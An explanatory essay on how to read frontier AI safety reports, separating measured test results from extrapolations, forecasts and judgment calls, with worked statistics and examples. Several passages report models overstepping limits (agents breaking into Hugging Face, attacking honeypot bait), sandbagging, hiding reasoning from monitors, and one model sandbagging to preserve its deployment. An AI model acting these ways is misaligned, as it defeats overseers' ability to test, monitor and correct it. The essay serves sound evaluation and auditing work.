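# Separating measured results from extrapolations in frontier model safety reports

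## What frontier safety reports contain

In frontier safety reports, the companies that build the most capable AI models describe the dangers their models may pose and the precautions they have taken. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the most material, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta publish similar documents. The reports mostly cover large-scale dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI systems that act against their operators' wishes, and AI research that automation makes too fast for anyone to supervise. They contain test scores, but also much that nobody measured, such as estimates of what more skilled users could get a model to do, forecasts, employees' impressions, and judgments about whether the risk is acceptable. A single paragraph often contains several of these.

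### System cards, risk reports and safety cases

A *system card* is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, safeguards and safety conclusions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, is more than 190 pages long and covers topics ranging from virology tests to the model's welfare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), released in April, is much shorter, and the commentator Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, called it "stingy" compared with Anthropic's. Google DeepMind often calls its version a model card, but Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, notes that it covers many of the same safety topics.

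A *risk report* is a periodic document that judges the overall risk from a developer's models, including internal ones. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy that ties safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly released model, plus any model in internal use that could pose significantly more risk than those in earlier reports. Anthropic's system cards update the latest risk report by explaining whether and how a new model changes the overall assessment.

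A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), safety cases developed in other industries after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following a list of rules made developers think hard enough about their own systems, and they spread to defence, aerospace and self-driving cars. They often inform "go/no go" decisions. Critics object that a good safety case is very hard to write and just as hard to review, so a poor one gives false assurance. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments for AI into four types: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it is trustworthy, or credible AI advisers vouch for it.

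The document types overlap. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the part on misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) is structured like a safety case, with eight numbered claims. The first, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is an argument from inability. The fifth, that safeguards would probably prevent the harm from certain kinds of misalignment, is an argument from control.

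Companies write all these documents about their own products, and use them to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. At Anthropic, in-house specialists draft the risk report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for deployment. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. The group works from internal reports on capabilities and safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company publishes the findings with each frontier release, so outside readers don't see quite the same documents as the people who made the decision.

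Frontier safety reports developed from model cards, which *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2018) proposed as short standard documents for comparing trained models on fairness as well as performance. According to Samadi, Meta introduced system cards in 2022, with Instagram's feed ranking as an early example, because a product may contain many models and a model card describes only one. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in 2023, after more than fifty experts had taken part in testing. Anthropic published the first safety framework that September. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts eleven companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. In February 2026 Anthropic published a "sabotage risk report" on Claude Opus 4.6 because ruling out that the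 model had reached its threshold for automated AI research now took assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later it rewrote its policy to require regular risk reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, came out on 1 September, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later.

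### Thresholds, determinations and tests

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous capability that, under a safety framework, calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a known kind of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new kind. Anthropic also has a threshold for AI research, which it counts as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. OpenAI calls its levels High and Critical. It does not release a model that reaches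 High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development.

A *determination* is the developer's stated conclusion on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The developer reaches it by weighing evidence, though it can read like a measurement. For CB-1, Anthropic wrote that full confidence is difficult and treated Opus 5 as over the threshold as a precaution. For CB-2, it decided that Opus 5 was under the threshold, although the model had done about as well on the automated tests as the stronger Claude Mythos 5, and sometimes slightly better. Part of the reason was a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a campaign and design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 had two runs, and delivered 17 unranked designs in one and nothing in the other. These three runs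 are relevant evidence, but Anthropic had no stated rule for how much they should count against the automated test scores, so its conclusion was a *judgment call*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the general procedure as Anthropic gathering a lot of data "and then we vibe". He agreed with the CB-2 determination for the November model, Mythos 5.2, but wanted to know what higher number would have reversed it.

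Scores depend on *elicitation*, the effort (prompts, tools, repeated attempts, extra training) made to get a model's best performance in a test. In one RNA sequence design task, Anthropic gave each model two hours of tool use, a graphics processor, a limit of a million tokens (fragments of text) and eight attempts. With less effort, the score may be too low. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's performance in a test and what it could achieve with more effort, and the original test cannot measure it.

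Many tests are also *proxy tasks*, which stand in for a dangerous activity that nobody can test directly, such as building a pathogen. For example, Anthropic asks models to predict which altered shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly. It calls success an early indicator, "necessary but insufficient", of skill with novel viral sequences. If that description is right, a failing score is more informative than a passing one, because a model that lacks a necessary skill also lacks the dangerous ability. Opus 5 passed, so the test can no longer rule out that ability, but it doesn't show that the model has it either.

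### Six kinds of statement

Most safety claims in these documents are one of six kinds. A *measured result* is a score or count observed in a test run under stated conditions. Allowances, inferences from proxy tasks and forecasts are *extrapolations*, meaning claims about untested conditions, tasks, models or dates that are inferred from tested ones. Opinions and overall ratings are mostly judgment calls.

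| Kind of statement | Example | What an auditor would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Observed score | Opus 5 scored 0.59 on virology questions with images, where experts averaged 0.221 (Anthropic) | Which version of the model, with which tools and how many attempts? Can someone else rerun it? |
| Allowance for untested capability | The risk that missing techniques had substantially lowered the 2024 scores was low (Anthropic) | How large is the allowance, and what evidence fixed its size? |
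| Inference from proxy task to real danger | Skill at designing RNA sequences is an early sign of skill at designing novel biological sequences generally (Anthropic) | What shows that success at the task goes with success at the real activity? |
| Forecast | The rate of AI progress will double, or will not (Anthropic counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one) | From what data, and what result by what date would prove it wrong? |
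| Opinion of staff or experts | Users of Mythos 5.2 said they could not have finished a task in 16 hours without it (the card, as Mowshowitz quotes it) | Whom did the developer ask, how did it choose them, and what stake do they have in the answer? |
| Overall rating | The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low" (Anthropic) | Which finding would have changed the rating? |

One kind can contain another. In the opinion example, 13 of the 16 participants in one exercise said that the task would have been impossible without the model. The count of 13 is a measured result, but what those participants believed is still an opinion, since nobody timed them on the same task without the model. Observed scores also depend on choices about what to test and report. For its weapons tests on Opus 5, Anthropic reported the highest score that any version of the model reached during training,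 including a version without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate a ceiling, but the score may not describe the model the public can use.

Safety reports also contain decisions, such as a company's choice to tighten its safeguards. An auditor can ask whether the company did so and on what grounds, but the decision is not evidence about the model.

Anthropic's policy already roughly separates measured results from extrapolations by listing the "factual information" that a risk report must contain separately from the "risk analyses". The separation is imperfect because the factual list includes discussion of how effective the safeguards are. Executive summaries, where many readers will stop, also tend to mix facts with analysis.

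### The cyber paragraph of the Opus 5.5 card

In the executive summary of the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic deals with cyber risk in five sentences.

Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the card. This is a measured result, and apparently a large improvement over Opus 5, which Anthropic had found in July to be substantially behind the earlier Mythos 5 at exploiting software vulnerabilities. An auditor would want to see the scores and test conditions, and would ask whether Anthropic ran any cyber evaluations that it left out of the card.

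Anthropic then writes, "We see no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities." This is an inference from the absence of evidence, not a test score, and its strength depends on how likely the tests were to expose such an ability in a model that had it. If the tests would expose it nine times in ten and never raise a false alarm, a clean result cuts the odds that the model has the ability to a tenth of what they were. If they would expose it only one time in ten, the odds fall by only a tenth. Anthropic doesn't give this detection rate in the summary or define "novel" there. Taken literally, the sentence describes what Anthropic has seen and could be true of a model that has the ability, but many readers will take it to mean that the model lacks it.

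The third sentence concerns safeguards. Opus 5.5 has the same cyber policy as Opus 5, which is a matter of fact. The claim that its safeguards are "comparably robust" to those on Fable 5.1 is a measured result only if it is based on scores.

Next, Anthropic announces a decision. Because of the model's capabilities, it has "opted for a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks" (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) while it works to reduce false positives from its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for misuse. A *safety margin* is usually the distance kept between a measured result and a danger level, to allow for error and untested capability. Here it means Anthropic accepts that the filters will stop some harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. The decision is not evidence about the model's abilities, though a hurried reader might mistake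 the word "safety" for a finding.

In the last sentence, Anthropic reports that it has not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This is another absence of evidence, and its weight depends on how hard and how long people looked.

Sorting the paragraph's claims shows which of them an objection would affect. A security researcher who is convinced that Opus 5.5 can invent new kinds of attack would reject the second sentence, but could still accept the comparison of scores and the decision, because the decision rests on the model's capabilities and not on their limits. If the researcher instead found a mistake in how Anthropic scored the tests, the comparison would no longer hold, and neither would part of the stated reason for the wider margin. Without the sorting, both objections would look like the same complaint that the cyber section is wrong.

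In the same summary, Anthropic states that Opus 5.5 remains far from substituting for the company's researchers and that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". One of the external testers was METR (2026), a research group that evaluates frontier models. METR had ten working days of access and used five tasks, and it wrote that its work was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold. The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only Anthropic's could easily mistake METR's work for a second opinion on the determination.

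By November, Mowshowitz was disputing Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the AI research threshold. He cited a METR estimate from a few days earlier that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. Anthropic's policy defines the threshold as a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities advance, which it distinguishes from a doubling of researchers' productivity. Two readers could therefore accept METR's estimate and still disagree about whether Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold. To resolve the disagreement, they would first have to establish which of those two quantities METR had estimated.

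## Test scores as they were observed

A test score is a measured result only when it is reported with the conditions of the test. A score of 63% could come from many different experiments. A reader needs to know which version of the model the developer ran, whether its safeguards were on, how many tasks there were, how many attempts the model had at each, and what tools and token budget it could use. The reader also needs to know who or what graded the answers, how often the grader errs, whether the developer left out any runs, and how much the score could have differed by chance. The STREAM checklist, a proposed reporting standard, covers much of the same information.

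### What the developer ran

A model's name does not always identify what was tested. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), but paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to Fable's cyber safeguards, which had interfered with tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. In July, users had complained that the earlier Fable 5 had become less capable. An outside tester found that its weights had not changed, but that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, so any score that included those tasks partly measured Opus 4.8.

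OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, and that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones because policies, graders and datasets change. If a chart combines scores from successive cards, the differences it shows may reflect changes in the test.

Scores also depend on the settings used in a test. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on hard problems from ExploitGym, an academic hacking benchmark. OpenAI then used the hardest of these problems to build a test in which the model has to capture a hidden "flag". It planted a second flag in the surrounding test infrastructure as bait, which a well-behaved model should leave alone. With production safeguards off and reasoning effort at its maximum,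 the older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the bait in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time. The two figures may refer to different effort settings.

Graders' mistakes matter most when the behavior is rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, and the grader catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The developer will then report a rate of about 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the flags will be false. A grader can also err more for one model than for another. OpenAI simulated Astra's deployment on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as with Sol. It identified misbehavior by judging the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely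 than Sol to put incriminating information there. That finding came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it may not apply to ordinary coding. Still, Astra could have received fewer flags partly because the grader missed more of its misbehavior. The number of flags is a measured result, but calling Astra "better aligned" is an inference that depends on how often the grader misses misbehavior in each model.

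The choice of tasks can also favor one model. OpenAI created a fixed set of jailbreak prompts using attacker models instructed to get past earlier GPT models, and it says the earlier models' lower scores are therefore expected. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had not supplied any of Astra's training data. This addresses the concern that Astra had been trained for the test, but it doesn't correct for the attackers having targeted Astra's predecessors.

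Some published numbers are wrong. Nineteen days after releasing the card, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a public test of health advice, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. It recorded the change in a log at the top of the card, which takes little effort and helps anyone who had already quoted the old figures.

### How much a score could differ by chance

Suppose a model passes 63 of 100 tasks, and the 100 are a random sample from a large pool of similar tasks. Count each pass as 1 and each failure as 0. A single result then has variance p(1−p), where p is the pass rate, and averaging n independent results divides the variance by n. The standard error, which is roughly how far the observed rate tends to fall from the rate over the whole pool, is the square root:

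SE = √(p(1−p)/n) = √(0.63 × 0.37 / 100) ≈ 0.048

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, here about 9.5 points, so it runs from 53.5% to 72.5%. Halving its width takes four times as many tasks. If a second model passed 70 of another 100 tasks, the 7-point difference would have an interval of ±13 points and could easily be due to chance. Giving both models the same tasks and comparing them task by task usually narrows the interval for the difference.

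A developer with 100 tasks may run each of them ten times and so have 1,000 results. Putting n = 1,000 into the formula gives an interval of ±3 points, which is too narrow, because ten attempts at one task mostly show how hard that task is for the model. The variance p(1−p) has two parts: B, which arises because some tasks are easier than others, and W, which is luck from one attempt to the next at the same task. With k attempts at each of n tasks,

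SE = √((B + W/k)/n)

Extra attempts shrink only W. If B and W are equal in the example, ten attempts per task narrow the interval from ±9.5 to ±7.0. If the model always passes some tasks and always fails the others, W is zero and the interval stays at ±9.5 however many attempts the developer pays for. (A reader who cares only about those 100 tasks, and not about others like them, can ignore B.)

SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If each attempt at each task had independently had a 55.9% chance of success, Sol would have solved 96% within four. It failed nearly a third of the tasks on all four attempts. Scores also need to be reported with the number of attempts, because Astra's result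 is 88.0% with one attempt and 99.2% with four.

The formula fails when the observed rate is zero, because it gives a standard error of zero. If n independent runs produce no case of some behavior, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n. In OpenAI's honeypot test, Astra never attacked the bait and captured the proper flag in 1.3% of cases. If both results come from the same runs, there were at least 75, since one success in fewer would round to 1.4% or more. Seventy-five runs without an attack would still be compatible with a true rate of about 4%, and perhaps more if many were repeated attempts at the same few problems. OpenAI cautioned that the test had only two planted services and unusually difficult problems, so the zero is limited evidence about other tasks.

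OpenAI reports 95% intervals beside its fixed jailbreak scores. Anthropic notes that Opus 5.5's slightly lower results on election integrity were within the margin of error. Such intervals normally account only for chance variation, not for grader mistakes, unrepresentative tasks or weak elicitation.

### Dangerous-capability tests at four developers

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared how seven developers reported tests for dangerous capabilities. It rated Anthropic's biology and chemistry reporting for Claude 4 Opus as highly detailed, with ten or more evaluations, and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed. DeepSeek had reported no such evaluations for R1. The newest reports contain much more information, but scores from different developers are still difficult to compare.

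In November, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in an exercise with human participants, some of whom worked on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). In the results that Mowshowitz quotes, graders rated the participants' reports, and no report written with any model so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders also estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The feasibility ratings are observed scores, though subjective, while the 15 days is an estimate. So is the 8.4, although the decimal point makes it look more like a measurement. The teams also reported significant problems with the products and tools they used, which may have lowered some of the ratings.

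For GPT-6.2, also released in November, OpenAI introduced Bio-Probe, which tests how well a model can estimate the probability that an experiment will support a given biological hypothesis. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the design, in which seven academics supplied 21 unpublished experimental results. Because the results are private, the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training, but outsiders cannot rerun the test. The sample is also small. A simple pass rate near 50% on 21 independent items would have an interval of ±21 points, and results from the same academic may not be independent.

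Irregular, an outside company, tested Meta's Muse Spark on two sets of cyber tasks, described in *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. One set consists of multistage attack scenarios, and the other covers separate skills in network security, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and avoiding detection. Both sets are proprietary, so only Irregular can repeat the measurement. Meta says in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* that it may not compare the model with Muse Spark 1.0 on newly introduced tests. Without that comparison, readers could not tell from those tests whether the newer model was more dangerous.

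Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, separates the assessment against Google's own danger levels from "additional static evaluations". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) similarly separates evaluations used to assess the High and Critical levels from "additional informational assessments". An auditor can therefore see which scores each developer treated as relevant to its determination and which it included for information.

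ExploitGym looks like the best benchmark for comparing developers, because it is academic and has scores for both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but those scores may come from different test conditions. noze lists 42.4% for Astra, 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% for Fable 5.1 and 22.0% for Opus 5. OpenAI obtained its highest cyber scores without production safeguards, in a form of the model that the public cannot use, while Fable 5.1 is by definition the configuration with extra cyber safeguards. If its 30.4% comes from the public version, some of the 12-point gap to Astra reflects safeguards rather than skill. A fair comparison would also require the same tools and token budgets.

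Tests on harmless topics are the easiest to reproduce. HealthBench and Astra are both public, and OpenAI gives the rule it uses to adjust for long answers, which tend to get more points from the graders. On the version for clinicians, it subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowers Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7. Weapons tests have the highest stakes but are the hardest for readers to check, because developers have reasons to publish less about them. The tasks could help people who want to cause harm, and published answers end up in training data.

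### The same model with and without its safeguards

A model can score zero on a capability test because it refuses to answer or because it lacks the ability. But it may stop refusing if someone finds a jailbreak or steals the weights. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research organization FAR.AI, that developers must test both before and after adding safeguards. The first test shows how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed, and the second shows whether they work. At the time, most companies reported only one of the two. Google had published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, while Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term.

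Bowen and colleagues also ran a small demonstration. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70 to 75% of a set of weapons-related chemistry questions correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 45%. The team then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and the other two models with fewer than 15%. Because o1 was close to GPT-4o in knowledge but to Gemini in refusals, it would be grouped differently depending on which measure was used alone. The team had no access to models without safeguards and had to use questions mild enough not to trigger the filters. They also describe their cut-offs for risk as arbitrary, so the experiment illustrates the argument and doesn't rank the models.

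The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, covers several variants of one model. One had the full production safeguards, another had the biological classifiers around the model switched off, and a third also lacked the safeguards trained into the model itself. SecureBio asked the variants for help with evading screening. Those with production safeguards refused every time. An early variant with only the classifiers off rarely refused, although earlier models had refused in the same set-up. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, and an updated variant refused every request. Someone testing only the finished product would have recorded a perfect score before and after the repair, and would have missed that the trained-in safeguards had been almost absent.

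"Without safeguards" can mean at least two things. OpenAI ran many of Astra's tests without system-level safeguards, which leaves the model's trained refusals in place. For a test of covert influence campaigns, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training. Meta says it tested Muse Spark before and after applying protections. All three approaches improve on reporting a single condition, but one company's tests without safeguards may not match another's.

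Reporting both conditions can also change how large an improvement looks. OpenAI tested how often its agents caused unintended harm, such as unauthorized purchases or data leaks, in simulated workplaces. Without instructions on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rate was 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.4% for Astra. With those instructions, which users get by default, it was 8.0% and 3.0%. Astra's rate was lower by a factor of about 5.5 without the instructions and about 2.7 with them.

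### Tests that have become too easy

A test is *saturated* when models score so high that it no longer separates them or rules anything out. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, another test of exploiting software flaws, but noze lists only 39.0% for a version dated June to August 2026. The newer tasks may be harder, or the older ones may have appeared in training data. In either case, the 100% is a lower bound on the model's skill at such tasks.

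A test can stop being informative at scores well below 100%. Five OpenAI models scored between 55.8 and 58.3 on HealthBench, and OpenAI believes the test is approaching a "noise ceiling", above which differences would reflect flaws in the questions or grading. OpenAI recommends the clinicians' version, where Astra leads Sol by 4.2 points, compared with 1.3 on HealthBench.

Safety tests can also become saturated. OpenAI dropped two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, because recent models had saturated them. When scores are near 100%, failure rates are easier to interpret than success rates. On the company's current prompt injection test, resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The test does not cover every attacker. Gray Swan, a company that specializes in attacking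 AI systems, tried 1,810 curated attacks on Astra with safeguards on, and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, that would be about 0.6% per attempt. This is closer to the 0.21% failure rate on OpenAI's test, but the 8.5% is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying.

Developers usually replace a saturated test with a harder one. OpenAI, for example, built its newer safety benchmarks around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The new scores show differences between models again, but readers can't use them to estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

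### Models that recognize a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, which inflates its safety score. It may also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities (sandbagging), which makes its capability score too low. Astra was able to sandbag without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. This shows that the model can sandbag when instructed, not that it does so habitually, but it weakens the assumption that a low score means the model tried and failed.

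Anthropic checked Mythos 5.2's internal states, as well as its written output, for recognition that it was being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure, in which an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript from an automated behavioral audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

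Chance is unlikely to explain the rise. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that Opus 5.5's audit had roughly 2,000 scenarios. If the review for Mythos 5.2 covered a similar number, the 43% figure has a margin of error of about ±2 points. The larger doubt is whether the investigator and the judge interpret the internal states correctly, which a larger sample would not resolve.

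Anthropic has acknowledged that test recognition affects its confidence in its models' safety, and its August risk report lists as a limitation that such recognition "may be more prevalent than we believe". But cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of recognition's effect on the model's behavior. This objection seems right, and it matters for anyone who wants to correct the audit scores, because a model could recognize every test and still act as it would elsewhere, in which case the 43% would be harmless.

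OpenAI measures a narrower behavior that it calls verbalized metagaming, which is reasoning in the chain of thought about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised its section on metagaming to stress that the measure counts only what the model writes down. A low count would therefore not show that the model seldom notices tests. OpenAI fairly describes the extrapolation from Astra's good alignment results, treating them as "some evidence of generalization" to be read alongside evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

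*where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester, found the highest rate of verbalized evaluation awareness it had seen in any model in Meta's Muse Spark. Muse Spark named Apollo and METR in its reasoning, called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", and sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, to preserve its deployment. Google addresses evaluation awareness and sandbagging together in its chapter on weapons misuse, which is sensible because sandbagging there could hide a dangerous ability.

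Breaking down the results by whether the model treated the situation as a test would help with the missing estimate. Suppose an audit of 1,000 transcripts finds ten cases of misbehavior, all among the 570 in which the model did not treat the situation as a test. The overall rate is 1%, but the rate among those 570 is about 1.75%, which is probably a better guide to behavior in real use. The comparison would still be imperfect, because scenarios that look like tests may also differ in how strongly they tempt the model. A better experiment would keep the scenario fixed and change only whether the model believes it is being tested.

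## Allowances for capability the tests did not bring out

A model that passes a test can do the task, at least under the conditions of the test. A model that fails may lack the ability, but it may instead have run out of tokens, lacked a tool that any real user would have, formatted its answer incorrectly, refused, or held back on purpose. Evaluators call a score a lower bound on capability because more effort on their part might turn some of the failures into passes.

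A test score is a lower bound on a model's capability only if the passes are genuine. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that training tasks may closely resemble test tasks even when the test set is kept out of training. A model that scores well because of that resemblance may do worse on real work.

### How effort raises a score

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluates frontier models. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common ways to improve a model's performance: using prompts that encourage planning, providing tools such as a command line, picking the best of several candidate answers, and adding a scaffold. A *scaffold* is the software around a model that passes it the results of its actions, prompts its next step and decides when it stops. According to AISI, research indicates that such techniques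 can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

The techniques work in different ways. A Python interpreter can do exact arithmetic that the model may do badly, and a scaffold can return error messages so that the model can correct an attempt that almost worked. Repeated attempts help if results vary and somebody can recognize a success. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 50 would succeed is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) changes the model itself. It can remove a habit that hides an ability, such as refusing, but it can also teach an ability the model lacked.

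An attacker may need only one success, so the average score can be the wrong measure. *Open-World Evaluations* argues that finding the upper end of a model's ability requires a few well-resourced trials, in which people step in to clear obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a CAPTCHA or a crashed server. People can't step in this way across hundreds of benchmark tasks.

The bookkeeping is simple:

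possible performance = measured score + elicitation gap

The test score is a measured result, but the elicitation gap, meaning the capability the tests did not bring out, is an extrapolation that developers often leave unstated. Its size depends on how much effort the reader assumes someone will make. On SRE-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.8 points higher with four attempts than with one, so that is the gap for someone who can try four times, but the gap for someone who can try a thousand times is unknown. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation is a claim about a testing configuration.

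Suppose a developer would treat a model as dangerous at a score of T, and the model scores S. The developer can rule out the danger only if bringing out the model's full capability would raise its score by less than T − S, the safety margin. The auditor's question is whether the increase could be larger.

### Two early re-tests

In April 2024 Meta published *CyberSecEval 2*, a suite of cybersecurity tests. One set consists of short C programs with a buffer overflow, a bug that lets an overlong input overwrite neighboring memory. The model must find an input that changes a particular number to a value in a narrow range, and it gets half credit for changing the number at all. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05. From this and similar results, Meta concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defense.

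Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, got the same OpenAI model to score 1.00. Meta's prompt had contained a whole source file and required an answer in a fixed format, with no room for reasoning. Glazunov and Brand let the model reason at length and gave it a code browser, a debugger, a Python interpreter and an automatic check of each solution. In their tests, twenty attempts with Meta's prompt brought the score to only 0.20. A single attempt in the new environment scored 0.71, and ten attempts there scored 1.00.

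The size of the gap varied greatly between models. With 20 attempts, the new environment raised the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's score only from 0.19 to 0.21, apparently because smaller models had trouble chaining the tools together. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to up to 0.72 after Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

Some of the gains came from something other than better elicitation. GPT-4 Turbo's score on another set of Meta's tests rose from 0.16 to 0.76, but Glazunov and Brand had also added software that detects memory errors more consistently, which by itself doubled the score for one attempt to 0.32. Some of the programs also had an unintended easy way to crash, and removing it lowered the 0.76 to 0.55. Glazunov and Brand still thought that models needed substantial progress before they could matter to the daily work of security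 researchers, so Meta's conclusion may have been correct, even though the 5% was very poor evidence for it.

The other early case involves RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, on which a starting solution scores 0 and a human expert scores 1. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, from February 2025, reports an average of 0.2386 for the new model on four of the tasks. Its predecessor, usually called Sonnet 3.6, scored about 0.21 in Anthropic's run, but METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from it on the same tasks. The difference between the two teams' results for Sonnet 3.6 was therefore about ten times the difference between the two models in Anthropic's results.

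Anthropic had warned that it used a modified subset, and that differences in infrastructure made its scores "not directly comparable" with METR's, so some of the 0.30 may reflect changes to the test rather than weaker elicitation. A score of 0.51 would not have shown expert performance, but it does suggest that Anthropic's number was a very loose lower bound. Both figures are now out of date. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which uses METR's logs and pass-or-fail scoring, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a success rate of about 0.97.

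### Measurements from 2026

AISI researchers have since measured the effect of larger budgets much more systematically. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with higher token limits. They had each model summarize its earlier work when its context filled up, and let it submit answers repeatedly. They deliberately kept the methods simple, so the results are lower bounds on what a determined team could achieve.

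On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, going from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million raised scores by an average of 11.9 points. Scores on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, rose by 11.7 points, though this result comes from only 12 problems and differed widely between models. Scores on HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, each rose by 0.3 points. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro was small partly because evaluators already run it with up to about 16 million tokens.

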